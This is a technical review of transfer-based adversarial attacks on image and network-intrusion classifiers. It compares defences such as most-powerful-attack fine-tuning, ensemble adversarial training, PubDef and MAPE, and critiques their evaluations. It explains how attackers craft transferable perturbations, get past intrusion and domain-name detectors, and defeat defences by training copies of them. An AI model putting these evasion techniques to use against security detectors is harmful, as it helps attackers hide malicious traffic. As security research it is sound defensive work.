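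The results make sense only as attack success rates, although the caption calls them test accuracy. Nearly all of them lie between 0 and 0.02. If they were accuracies, the detector would recognise almost no attacked samples, yet the paper recommends the method. The target is the nine-layer network throughout, and the numbers after I-FGSM are strength settings. Read this way, the results compare with the earlier transfer results as follows.

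| Data | Fine-tuned on | Attack tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device traffic | JSMA | I-FGSM, 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| Device traffic | JSMA | I-FGSM, 0.001 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Device traffic | JSMA | L-BFGS | 0% | 20.1% |
| Domain names | I-FGSM, either setting | L-BFGS | 63% | 0.1% |
| Domain names | L-BFGS | I-FGSM, 0.01 | 100% | 2.0% |
| Domain names | L-BFGS | I-FGSM, 0.001 | 100% | 0.1% |

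The domain-name results are good evidence that protection against one attack can carry over to another, at least for samples from this one source. Fine-tuning on I-FGSM at one strength also stopped it at the other, which is less surprising.

On the device traffic, fine-tuning could not improve the results, because none of the three attacks tested had fooled the target before. Afterwards, L-BFGS succeeded a fifth of the time, so moving the boundary to stop JSMA seems to have made the network vulnerable elsewhere. The paper also does not report how each network performs against the attack used to fine-tune it. JSMA fooled the device-traffic target 99.6% of the time before fine-tuning, but the paper gives no figure for JSMA afterwards.

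### The second test, with eight attacks

In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization*, Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used UNSW-NB15, a dataset that mixes realistic normal traffic with synthetic attacks. They reduced each record to 42 features, arranged these in a six-by-seven grid, and enlarged the grid to a 64-by-64 image. A shallow network with three convolutional layers classified 95.9% of test records correctly, and a deep one with eight layers classified 96.4%.

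They drew 500 malicious records for each network and ran eight types of attack directly on it, trying to make the records look legitimate. On each network, six of the eight types succeeded at least 96% of the time. DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary, was the weakest on both, succeeding 38% of the time on the shallow network and 58% on the deep one.

Nowroozi and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each attack and tested each copy on the stored samples from the other attacks. This is more informative than choosing one attack in advance because it shows which choices would have worked. The paper's scores are the share of attacked samples that a copy recognised as malicious, so higher is better.

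For the deep network, every copy scored at least 95% on every attack. Most scores for the shallow network were just as high, but six of its nine copies recognised at most 1% of the PGD samples. (Two of the nine were fine-tuned on different strengths of the same attack.) The paper's text attributes these low scores to the copy fine-tuned on PGD, but according to the labels in its table, they came from other copies tested on PGD samples.

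If the labels are right, the exception contradicts the assumption behind the method. I-FGSM was the most successful attack on the shallow network, at 100%, so it was the right choice for fine-tuning under this method. PGD was slightly weaker, at 99%, yet the copy fine-tuned on I-FGSM recognised none of the PGD samples.

The size of the perturbations may be part of the reason. PGD changed the shallow network's input values by an average of 26 on a scale of 255. The copies trained on FGSM and BIM, which made average changes of 80 and 30, recognised about 90% of the PGD samples. The copies that failed had trained on attacks that made average changes of 3 or less. But every copy recognised at least 97% of the BIM samples, so size can't explain everything.

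Nowroozi and colleagues next ran the same attacks on the fine-tuned copies. They report, without giving figures, that the attacks could "perfectly fool" these copies, and conclude that MPA fine-tuning does not secure either network. In the journal version of the paper, Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) still rank MPA fine-tuning below their own proposal, feature randomisation.

### How much the stored samples show

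The fine-tuned copies recognised nearly all the stored samples but failed completely against new attacks. This is because an attack exploits the weaknesses of the model it runs on, and the stored samples came from attacks on the original network, while the new attacks ran on the copies. Nowroozi had already pointed out in the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (2020) that researchers who evaluate such detectors implicitly assume that the attacker keeps attacking the original network.

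Even as a test against such an unsuspecting attacker, the stored samples are inconclusive. Nowroozi and colleagues describe a single draw of 500 malicious records per network and mention no separate records for testing. A copy fine-tuned on the I-FGSM version of a record may therefore have classified the L-BFGS version correctly because it had been trained on almost the same record with the label "malicious".

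All the attacked records were also malicious, so a network that called everything malicious would score 100%. The paper doesn't report how often the fine-tuned copies raised false alarms on legitimate traffic. Six of the shallow copies can't have been calling everything malicious, because their near-zero PGD scores mean they missed almost all of those records, but the deep copies might have been. The image forensics test did not have this problem, because AUC compares manipulated images with untouched ones, and a detector that gives both the same score gets 0.5.

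Some of the perturbations were also tiny. On the deep network, L-BFGS changed the average input value by about 0.08 on a scale of 255. Such samples tend to lie just across the decision boundary, so almost any further training might correct their classification. Katzir and Elovici's barely successful examples, for instance, mostly failed even on undefended networks.

### Fixed samples and fresh ones

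Written as a formula, the method shows why the attacks worked again. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the ordinary training set and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the original model, the defender solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}\,\cup\,\mathcal{D}_A} L(\theta, x, y), \qquad \mathcal{D}_A = \{(x+\delta(x,\theta_0),\; y)\},$$

where $\delta(x,\theta_0)$ is the perturbation that the attack found for input $x$ on the original model. Training changes $\theta$, but the perturbations still depend on $\theta_0$. Once the network classifies the stored samples confidently, they contribute almost nothing more to the loss, and training has little reason to close the gaps that remain.

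Adversarial training instead uses $\delta(x,\theta)$, so the perturbations change as the weights do. If fixing one weakness creates another, the next batch of attacked samples will probably exploit the new one, and the loss rises again. A defender using MPA fine-tuning can imitate this by attacking the fine-tuned model, storing the new samples and training again. Nowroozi calls this pattern a cat-and-mouse loop, in which each side responds to the other's last move. Adversarial training repeats this loop thousands of times before deployment.

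Attack times in the 2022 study give a rough idea of how much computation stored samples save. On the shallow network, PGD took 3,000 seconds to attack 500 records, or six seconds each. At that rate, attacking each of the 223,633 malicious training records once would take more than two weeks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow search for very small perturbations, took about two minutes per record, so attacking them all would take roughly 300 days. Better hardware and a faster implementation would cut these times a great deal, but adversarial training would need new samples on every pass through the data, whereas MPA fine-tuning needs a few hundred samples once.

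### Testing the defence against transfer attacks

The rerun was a white-box test, so it shows only that MPA fine-tuning does not protect a model when the attacker has its weights. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost almost half its accuracy to a white-box attack but hardly any to a transfer attack from an ordinary source model. A fine-tuned network could likewise fail a white-box test entirely and still do well against transfer attacks.

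This also makes the paper's ranking of the two defences unfair. Nowroozi and colleagues rejected MPA fine-tuning because of attacks run directly on the fine-tuned networks, but tested feature randomisation only with samples made on the original networks. On these samples, most of the fine-tuned copies scored above 95%, while feature randomisation mostly scored between 60% and 76% at its better settings. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer feature randomisation as a defence against transfer attacks.

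The 2021 study came closer to the right test because its attacks came from a different network. But the fine-tuning and test samples apparently came from the same source model, whereas a real attacker will have trained their own.

To settle the matter, an experiment would need three versions of the target: the original, a copy fine-tuned on the most powerful attack, and a control copy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary records. The control is needed because extra training alone may stop attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. The experimenters would then train several new source models with different starting weights, architectures and training samples, and fine-tune half of them in the same way as the target to represent attackers who know about the defence. They would craft every attack using only the source models, with the same perturbation budget and on records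 not used in fine-tuning. The results should include each target's accuracy under the most damaging combination of source and attack, and its false alarms on legitimate traffic.

For network traffic, the attacks should also change the 42 original features rather than the enlarged image, because changing the image's 4,096 values separately may create an image that no real record could produce. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks On Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) suggests that stored signatures of constrained attacks could help stop new variants in real systems, so the defence may do better under realistic limits than the rerun implies.

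If the fine-tuned target beat the control against every source, the stored samples would have made it more robust in general. If it withstood attacks from the ordinary sources but not from the fine-tuned ones, it would be safe only from attackers who don't know about the defence or can't reproduce it. If the control did equally well, the defender could skip the search for the most powerful attack and train the model a little longer instead.

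## Training on attacks made with other models

The stored samples in most-powerful-attack fine-tuning came from attacks on the defended network. A defender can instead generate training examples by attacking other people's networks, as a transfer attacker would.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, came to this idea while looking for adversarial training that worked on ImageNet. At that scale, researchers used one-step attacks to save computation. But a network trained on one-step attacks against itself can lower its loss by bending its loss surface close to each image, which is called gradient masking, and remain easy to fool.

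This happened in tests with an Inception v3 network hardened in this way. The network classified 73.4% of images correctly under a one-step white-box attack, but only 35.2% when the attacker used half the allowed perturbation on a random step before following the gradient. Following the gradient for two steps did less damage, leaving accuracy at 41.7%, so a random direction was a better first step for the attacker than the network's own gradient.

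The remedy is to generate some of the adversarial training examples with other models that are already trained. For each batch, the defender randomly picks either the network being trained or one of these outside models to generate the examples. Training doesn't change the outside models' gradients, so the network can lower its loss on their examples only by classifying them correctly. The table shows Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The transfer attacks came from models not used in training.

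| Source of the training attacks | Clean accuracy | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| The network itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Itself and two outside models | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Itself and three outside models | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

The third outside model added only 0.6 points against transfer attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from making the attacks with models other than the one being trained, and only slightly from the variety of the attacks.

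Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues also entered a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in a 2017 competition, where it finished first of 70 defences in the opening round. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the submitted attacks. The images were easy, and it classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. The eventual winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks, so a high average did not mean that a defence withstood every attack. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network.

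### What later attacks did to it

The most damaging transfer attacks in the original tests took a single step, because the iterated attacks of the time transferred poorly. Iterated attacks that transferred better soon followed. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) used six source models at once, some of them adversarially trained, and reports that more than 40% of the resulting adversarial examples fooled the Inception v3 trained with three outside models.

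Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, did far more damage with four ordinary source models. They had noticed that the defended networks based their predictions on different parts of the image from ordinary networks, so a perturbation tuned to an ordinary network's favourite regions missed. Their attack looks for a perturbation that still works when the image moves a few pixels in any direction. For convolutional networks, the attacker can approximate this cheaply by blurring the gradient before taking its sign:

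$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $W$ is a 15-by-15 blurring kernel and $*$ stands for convolution. With a budget of 16/255, the plain one-step attack fooled the three networks from ensemble adversarial training 13% to 28% of the time. Blurring combined with momentum and random resizing fooled them 78% to 85% of the time. The images came from the 2017 competition and were easy to classify, so ordinary mistakes probably account for little of this.

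The attackers in this experiment knew nothing about the defence. Robustness to the transfer attacks of 2017 did not extend to those of 2019. Researchers still use the same networks as targets, for instance in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), although success against them is weak evidence that an attack would work against newer defences.

The idea also works on other architectures. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) describes a vision transformer whose classification layer was trained on PGD examples made with a fixed source model. This training raised its accuracy against attacks made with a larger transformer from 7.7% to 66%.

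### PubDef's attacker

PubDef, the defence of Sitawarin and colleagues, drops the learner's own attacks and trains only on clean images and attacks from public models. It starts from a narrower attacker, who has three properties:

- They can download every public model for the task and run white-box attacks on it.
- They cannot train or fine-tune a model, because they lack the data, the skill or the money.
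- They can submit one or more adversarial examples to the target, but cannot refine an attack through repeated queries.

PubDef has these restrictions because it is meant to be one of several defences, which Sitawarin and colleagues compare to layers of Swiss cheese. Other layers deal with white-box and query attacks, so PubDef has to stop only someone who downloads a model, runs an attack on it and uploads the result. On their project page, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, they argue that this attack takes the fewest resources and will therefore be the most common.

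### The game

If the attacker can only choose from a list of models and a list of attack algorithms, the number of possible attacks is finite. We can then treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks an attack, the defender picks a model, and the defender's payoff is the model's accuracy. In a hypothetical example with two public source models, A and B, the defender trains one model against each.

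| | Attack from A | Attack from B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained against A | 95% | 50% |
| Model trained against B | 50% | 95% |

A defender who always uses the first model gets 50%, because the attacker will choose source B. A defender who tosses a coin for every image gets 72.5% whatever the attacker does. The attacker can likewise hold the defender to 72.5% by tossing a coin between the sources. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is the game's equilibrium. In general, with payoff matrix $R$ and with $\pi_D$ and $\pi_A$ for the probabilities that the two sides give to their options, its value is

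$$r^* = \max_{\pi_D}\,\min_{\pi_A}\; \pi_D^{\top} R\, \pi_A .$$

Sitawarin and colleagues measured a payoff matrix for four public source models and four CIFAR-10 models, each trained against one of the sources, with PGD as the only attack. Each trained model did well against its own source, and the equilibrium value was 73.0%.

Nothing forces the defender to train a separate model for each source, however. A single network can train on all the attacks at once:

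$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_i, y)\Big].$$

Here $x^{\text{adv}}_i$ is the image after attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight the defender gives that attack. With equal weights, the single model scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four sources. It would therefore score 90.4% even against an attacker who always chose the second source, far above the equilibrium value of 73.0%, which was low because the defender was restricted to specialists.

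The theorem that guarantees an equilibrium no longer applies to this larger game, and no efficient way to find one is known. Sitawarin and colleagues tried heuristics that give more weight to the attacks that are currently most effective. On CIFAR-10, these performed about the same as drawing one attack at random for each training step. The choice of method mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy under the worst attack ranged from 57.3% to 63.0% across the six training methods.

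### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so PubDef uses a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model was trained mattered most, more than its architecture. They sort public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur. The defender starts with the most robust model from each group, or any model from the ordinary group. The defender then runs attacks from all the public models and replaces a chosen model if another in its group does more damage.

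On CIFAR-10, this choice gave 88.6% accuracy under the worst attack. Picking a random model from each group gave 77.3% on average. Random picks that could leave a group out gave 62.9%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training. Adding sources beyond the first four, up to all 24 in the study, raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

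### Results against 264 attacks

Half of the 24 public models in the full test were hardened in some way. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations of model and attack algorithm.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
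| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

A slightly simpler training method gave 62.3% on ImageNet, the figure that Sitawarin and colleagues use in their summary. More than half of PubDef's lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet corresponds to its higher clean accuracy, but the attacks also reduced its accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, the worst attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by 7.5 points and the adversarially trained model's by 16.5. The comparison uses the best adversarially trained model with PubDef's architecture, and one with a different architecture might be stronger.

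TRS in the table is the ensemble that accompanies the TRS bound, made up of smooth models with dissimilar gradients. A similar ensemble, DVERGE, trains each member on adversarial examples made with the others. Without adversarial training, TRS kept only 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and DVERGE 33.4%. With it, they reached 66.7% and 59.6%, still below a single adversarially trained model. DVERGE had only 6.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so its score there isn't a useful measure of resistance to transfer attacks.

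These results probably occur because both methods make the ensemble's members differ from one another, while this attacker uses models from outside the ensemble. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a variant that penalizes similarity between one new model and the public source models. It reached 49.9%, better than plain TRS but far below PubDef. Pushing gradients apart seems to be a less direct way to teach a model to classify attack images than adding those images to the training set.

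### How far the protection carries over

PubDef trained on at most four of the 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of the others. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. The models left out of training were not completely unseen, because the swapping step tests the defence against every public model. That step led to one swap on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of how the defence performs against unseen models.

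Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks occupy only a small part of the space the perturbation budget allows. Perturbations from different $\ell_\infty$-trained sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and about 15 directions accounted for 90% of their variation in the three images examined. This would explain why training on a few examples is enough. But perturbations from ordinary sources had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, and PubDef resisted those as well, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

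Leaving out one group of sources at a time shows where the protection stops.

| Group missing from training | Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 80.6% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the group left out of training. A model trained against a single $\ell_2$ source kept over 80% accuracy against the $\ell_\infty$ group, but one trained against an $\ell_\infty$ source had little protection against the $\ell_2$ group. PubDef therefore works well against new models similar to those used in training, but against other kinds its accuracy can fall below the adversarially trained model's 68.8%.

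### Attackers outside the threat model

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef is also vulnerable to query attacks. Square, which adjusts the image according to the target's confidence scores, reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%.

The defender is supposed to stop query attacks by other means, and Sitawarin and colleagues tested adding random noise to each input. At the stronger noise setting, PubDef reached 79.8% accuracy under the same attack and the adversarially trained model reached 78.9%. The noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which is still above the other model's 85.0%. A defender who needs both PubDef and the noise therefore loses much of the clean accuracy that made PubDef attractive.

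### Cheaper training

Like most powerful attack fine-tuning, PubDef saves computation by using attacked images made in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that if one pass of adversarial training through the data takes time $T$, PubDef needs $16T$ to prepare the attacks and $0.2T$ for each pass. Fifty passes, including preparation, would take $26T$, compared with $50T$ for adversarial training. A defender who trains several models needs to prepare the attacks only once.

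In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) reduce computation even further. They add 100,000 PGD examples to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fine-tune an already trained network for 30 passes, each using only the 50,000 images on which the network is least confident. In their comparison, standard adversarial training generates 5 million examples. Under an attack built on several source models, their method kept 87.1% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for PGD adversarial training and 82.6% for ensemble adversarial training.

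The network was more accurate under a PGD transfer attack (88.6%) than on clean images (83.8%), which is a reason to be cautious about its measured robustness. The attacker computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may contain information about that label, and a network trained on thousands of similar perturbations could learn to use it. If so, part of the measured robustness comes from training on one family of attacks. An extended version with synthetic images, more attack types and further data augmentation raised clean accuracy to 96.7%, but accuracy under one of the stronger transfer attacks was again slightly higher, at 97.1%.

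### Removing the perturbation

A different way to use outside models is to leave the classifier alone and clean its input. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, place a second network in front of the classifier. It is a U-Net, a type of network that turns one image into another, and it estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. If $E$ is this network and $\zeta$ its weights, training solves

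$$\min_{\zeta}\; L\big(\theta,\; x+\delta - E_\zeta(x+\delta),\; y\big),$$

where $\theta$, the weights of a finished classifier, stay fixed. The aim is an image that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not $E$ has recovered the exact perturbation.

A cleaner trained on attacks from one model works less well on attacks from others, so MAPE rotates through ten. After a batch with model $i$, it picks model $j$ for the next batch with probability

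$$P_j \;\propto\; \ln(1 + W_{ij})\left(1 - \frac{M_j}{\sum_k M_k}\right).$$

$W_{ij}$ measures how much the outputs of models $i$ and $j$ differ on the same data, so this factor favours a model unlike the last one. $M_j$ counts how often training has already used model $j$, and its factor keeps a few unusual models from being used too often. This correction is mild, with a factor of 0.8 for a model used in 20% of batches and 0.95 for one used in 5%.

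Liu and colleagues tested each component with PGD attacks generated with ShuffleNet, a small network not used in training. The target was a ResNet-34 on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Cleaner | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 1.3% |
| Trained with one source | 74.6% | 63.6% |
| Ten sources, random order | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| Ten sources, scheduled order (MAPE) | 74.9% | 70.4% |

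Training on attacks from a single source model already provides most of the protection. Across four attack algorithms and three convolutional source models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, MAPE averaged 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on Mini-ImageNet. The same cleaner also protected a VGG-19 and a vision transformer without retraining.

MAPE's ten training sources are all convolutional networks. When the attack came from a vision transformer, MAPE kept 64% to 66% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, less than against ShuffleNet, even though the transformer's attacks did much less damage to the undefended target. PubDef was also weakest against the kind of source missing from its training. Liu and colleagues list no adversarially trained or corruption-trained sources, which mattered most for PubDef. Their 95.0% is an average, while PubDef's 88.6% is a worst case over a much more varied set of attacks,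 so the higher number does not mean that MAPE is better.

### An attacker who trains a private source

PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who train their own models. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined, well-funded attacker could do this and might get past the defence, but they did not test it. The likely outcome depends on the kind of model the attacker trains.

Attacks made with an ordinary new network would probably achieve little, because PubDef held up against many public models it had not trained on. A network hardened in some unfamiliar way could do more, and the 56.9% in the missing-group test gives an idea of how much. The most worrying option is a copy of the defence. An attacker could train one for CIFAR-10 and attack it, because the training images, the public source models and the PubDef code are all available.

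The advantage of a matching source, which Mądry and colleagues found on one network, holds more widely. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks against a large collection of models. They found that hardened sources worked better against hardened targets, by at least 4.6 points on average on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 on ImageNet. Those sources were hardened in whatever way their makers had chosen, whereas two of the newer defences were tested against attacks made on closer copies of the defended models.

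Yang, Lin and colleagues gave the attacker different parts of their training recipe. Without the augmented training set, the attacker never brought accuracy down to 82%. With that set, the attacker reduced the basic method's accuracy to between 53% and 68%. When the attacker also had the training loss, accuracy fell to 35% for one architecture and 43% for the other. The extended version did slightly worse in this last case (31% and 39%), which they consider close to a white-box attack and unlikely in practice. But an attacker who knows the recipe can build a similar training set from public images, and the experiment doesn't show how much less effective that would be than using the exact set.

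Liu and colleagues let the attacker train copies of the classifier and the cleaner, using the same architectures and data but different starting weights. Different attacks made with these copies cut MAPE's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet to between 51% and 64%. MAPE still did better than every other defence they tested, and adversarial training reached only 29% to 32%. They attribute MAPE's lead to the many random choices in its training, which should make two copies less alike. When the attacker had the actual weights, iterated attacks cut MAPE's accuracy to 2.3% or less.

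An attacker may not need to train a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues conclude in their review that attacks on several source models at once are more effective when those models are fine-tuned, but PubDef's threat model also forbids fine-tuning. Sitawarin and colleagues did test attacks on four unmodified public models together. These did less damage than attacks from the best single source, leaving accuracy at 91.7% rather than 88.6%.

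Excluding private source models is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. The assumption fits best where good models are public but their training data are not, and where a failed attempt gets the attacker caught, as with a login system. If the data are public, as they are for every benchmark in these experiments, anyone with a graphics card can train a private source model. If neither the data nor the models are public, the attacker has nothing to download, but the defender also has no public models to use in training PubDef.

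## Changing the target's architecture

Most powerful attack fine-tuning and PubDef change the examples a target learns from, but a defender can also change the network itself. Researchers call a difference between source and target a mismatch, which can be in the architecture, the training data or both.

### Three kinds of mismatch in network traffic

Before testing fine-tuning, Nowroozi and colleagues measured in a 2021 study how much each kind of mismatch hinders transfer. They used the same nine-layer and fifteen-layer convolutional networks as in the fine-tuning tests, and added the RIPE Atlas dataset to the device traffic and domain names. RIPE Atlas data comes from a worldwide network of internet probes, and the task is to identify which application produced a flow of data. They ran I-FGSM, JSMA, L-BFGS, PGD and DeepFool on 250 samples per source and counted an attack as transferable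 if it fooled the target more than half the time.

When source and target shared an architecture but had different training data, no attack fooled the target more than 20% of the time, and most never fooled it at all. When both architecture and data differed, the highest success rate was 4%. Success rates were higher when only the architecture differed. The table gives success rates on the target for the two datasets also used in the fine-tuning experiments.

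| Attack and setting | Device traffic, 9 → 15 layers | Device traffic, 15 → 9 layers | Domain names, 9 → 15 layers | Domain names, 15 → 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 0.1 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% |
| I-FGSM, 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| I-FGSM, 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| JSMA, 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 50.2% | 0% |
| JSMA, 0.01 | failed on source | 99.6% | 9.0% | failed on source |
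| L-BFGS | 0.4% | 0% | 4.0% | 63.0% |
| PGD | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 32.0% |
| DeepFool | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |

Nowroozi and colleagues list five transferable cases, with success rates from 63% to 100%. They omit the 50.2% result in the third column, which also passes their threshold.

The datasets pose different tasks, so these results are weak evidence that different data protect a target better than a different architecture. Someone who wants to get a malware-generated domain name past a filter would build the attack on a model of domain names, not on a model of webcam traffic. There is no reason to expect a perturbation that hides a botnet from a traffic detector to affect a domain-name filter, so we can learn little from its failure about attackers who collect their own data for the right task.

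The RIPE Atlas results for networks with different architectures don't help either. No attack there succeeded more than 1.4% of the time, but the listed perturbation sizes are identical to those for the other two datasets, so the attacked samples were probably made on networks trained for other tasks.

Some of the weaker settings transferred better than the stronger ones. For I-FGSM, this may be partly because the setting hardly measures strength. In the software used, the setting is the size of the interval at which the attack tries a range of strengths, and the attack keeps the strength that changes the input least. Running times fit this description, since they rise about tenfold each time the setting falls tenfold. On the domain names, the three settings produced nearly the same average change, between 5.8 and 6.0 on a scale of 255. That makes the jump from 41% to 100% harder to explain,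 because a finer search should stop closer to the source model's decision boundary and produce examples that transfer less well.

The JSMA results are even stranger. On device traffic, perturbations with an average size of 2.9 from the fifteen-layer network never fooled the nine-layer network, while perturbations a tenth of that size fooled it 99.6% of the time. Nowroozi and colleagues don't explain this. An error in preparing the samples seems about as likely as a real property of the two networks.

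### An LSTM as the target

Where attacks did transfer, Nowroozi and colleagues propose replacing the convolutional target with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). A convolutional network slides small filters across its input to detect local patterns. An LSTM reads its input as a sequence and updates an internal memory at each step.

The change reduced the success rate of the small-step JSMA attack on device traffic from 99.6% to 23.6%, and that of L-BFGS on domain names from 63% to 0.1%. The paper concludes that a mismatch in architecture is enough to prevent transfer.

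That conclusion goes well beyond two results. The table contains three other transferable cases, all with 100% success, but the study reports no LSTM results for them. Of the two attacks tested, one is the JSMA setting that behaved oddly. The other, L-BFGS, produces samples close to the source's boundary, which almost any change to the target can defeat. A new convolutional network with different starting weights might have resisted the attacks too, but the study did not include one as a control. It also doesn't report the LSTM's clean accuracy, so a reader can't tell how much accuracy the defender would lose by switching to it.

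Most importantly, every attack came from a convolutional network. An attacker who suspects that the target is an LSTM can train one as the source. An experiment would need to use both kinds of network as source and as target to show whether LSTMs are harder to fool or merely unlike the source. If attacks transferred between LSTMs as often as between convolutional networks, the defence would work only until the attacker learned about it.

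*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio et al., 2025) tests how much an attacker gains from knowing the target, using detectors that monitor the messages exchanged by a car's electronic components. The black-box attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture and trains a source on separate data, such as recordings from a car of the same model. These attacks reduced detection performance by up to 43%, compared with up to 60% for white-box attacks, so hiding both the architecture and the training data didn't prevent serious damage. Networks that predict the next message were the best sources. Detectors built on autoencoders, which compress their input and try to reconstruct it, resisted attacks better. With the wrong source, however, the perturbation sometimes made malicious messages easier to detect than if the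 attacker had left them unchanged.

### The same test on photographs

The three mismatch conditions come from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper that used a fairer kind of data mismatch. Both of its datasets contain ordinary photographs, one from three cameras and the other from phones and tablets. With either dataset, the network has the same task of detecting whether someone has resized a photograph or applied a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

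The source was always a network with three convolutional layers. In the tests with a different architecture, the target was a nine-layer network whose design was used again later in the traffic study. The table shows how often I-FGSM fooled the target. Where two figures appear, each is for one direction of transfer between the photo collections.

| Task | What differs | Larger step (0.01) | Smaller step (0.001) |
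|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering | photographs | 84.5%, 94.2% | 4%, 7% |
| Median filtering | architecture | 82.5% | 18.1% |
| Median filtering | both | 79.6% | 0.8% |
| Resizing | photographs | 69.2%, 0.2% | 4.9%, 0% |
| Resizing | architecture | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Resizing | both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

JSMA transferred in only one case, succeeding 78.2% of the time between two networks of the same architecture trained on different photographs. Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer, unlike attacks on networks that recognise objects. They also conclude that a defender can benefit from this by limiting what the attacker knows.

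The results for the larger step support a narrower conclusion. For median filtering, attacks with this step succeeded about 80% of the time or more under every kind of mismatch, including complete mismatch. The failures with the smaller step are weak evidence about real attacks, because it changed pixels by only about a quarter of a grey level on average, and rounding would usually remove that change when the attacker saves the image. The larger step changed pixels by about 2.5 grey levels, which Barni and colleagues say left visible artefacts in smooth areas.

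The resizing results support the defence more strongly, since even attacks with the larger step almost never transferred to the nine-layer network. The suggested explanation is that median filtering leaves such obvious traces that shallow and deep networks learn to detect the same ones, while resizing allows them to rely on different ones. If so, changing the architecture would help most on tasks that a network can solve in several ways.

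### Pushing past the boundary

Two years later, a group that included two of the same researchers showed that much of this protection came from the way the attacks stopped. Popular attack software aims for the smallest perturbation that works, so it stops as soon as the source changes its answer. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, made it continue until the source was confidently wrong. If $z_{\text{wrong}}$ and $z_{\text{right}}$ are the scores that the source gives to the two possible labels, the attack now stops only when

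$$z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}} > c .$$

The standard attack has $c = 0$. Suppose the source and target usually disagree about this difference by up to 2 points. An attack that stops at a difference of 0.1 on the source could produce anything from −1.9 to 2.1 on the target. If all values in that range are equally likely, it will fail almost half the time. An attack that continues to 5 on the source will produce a difference between 3 and 7 on the target, so it will succeed.

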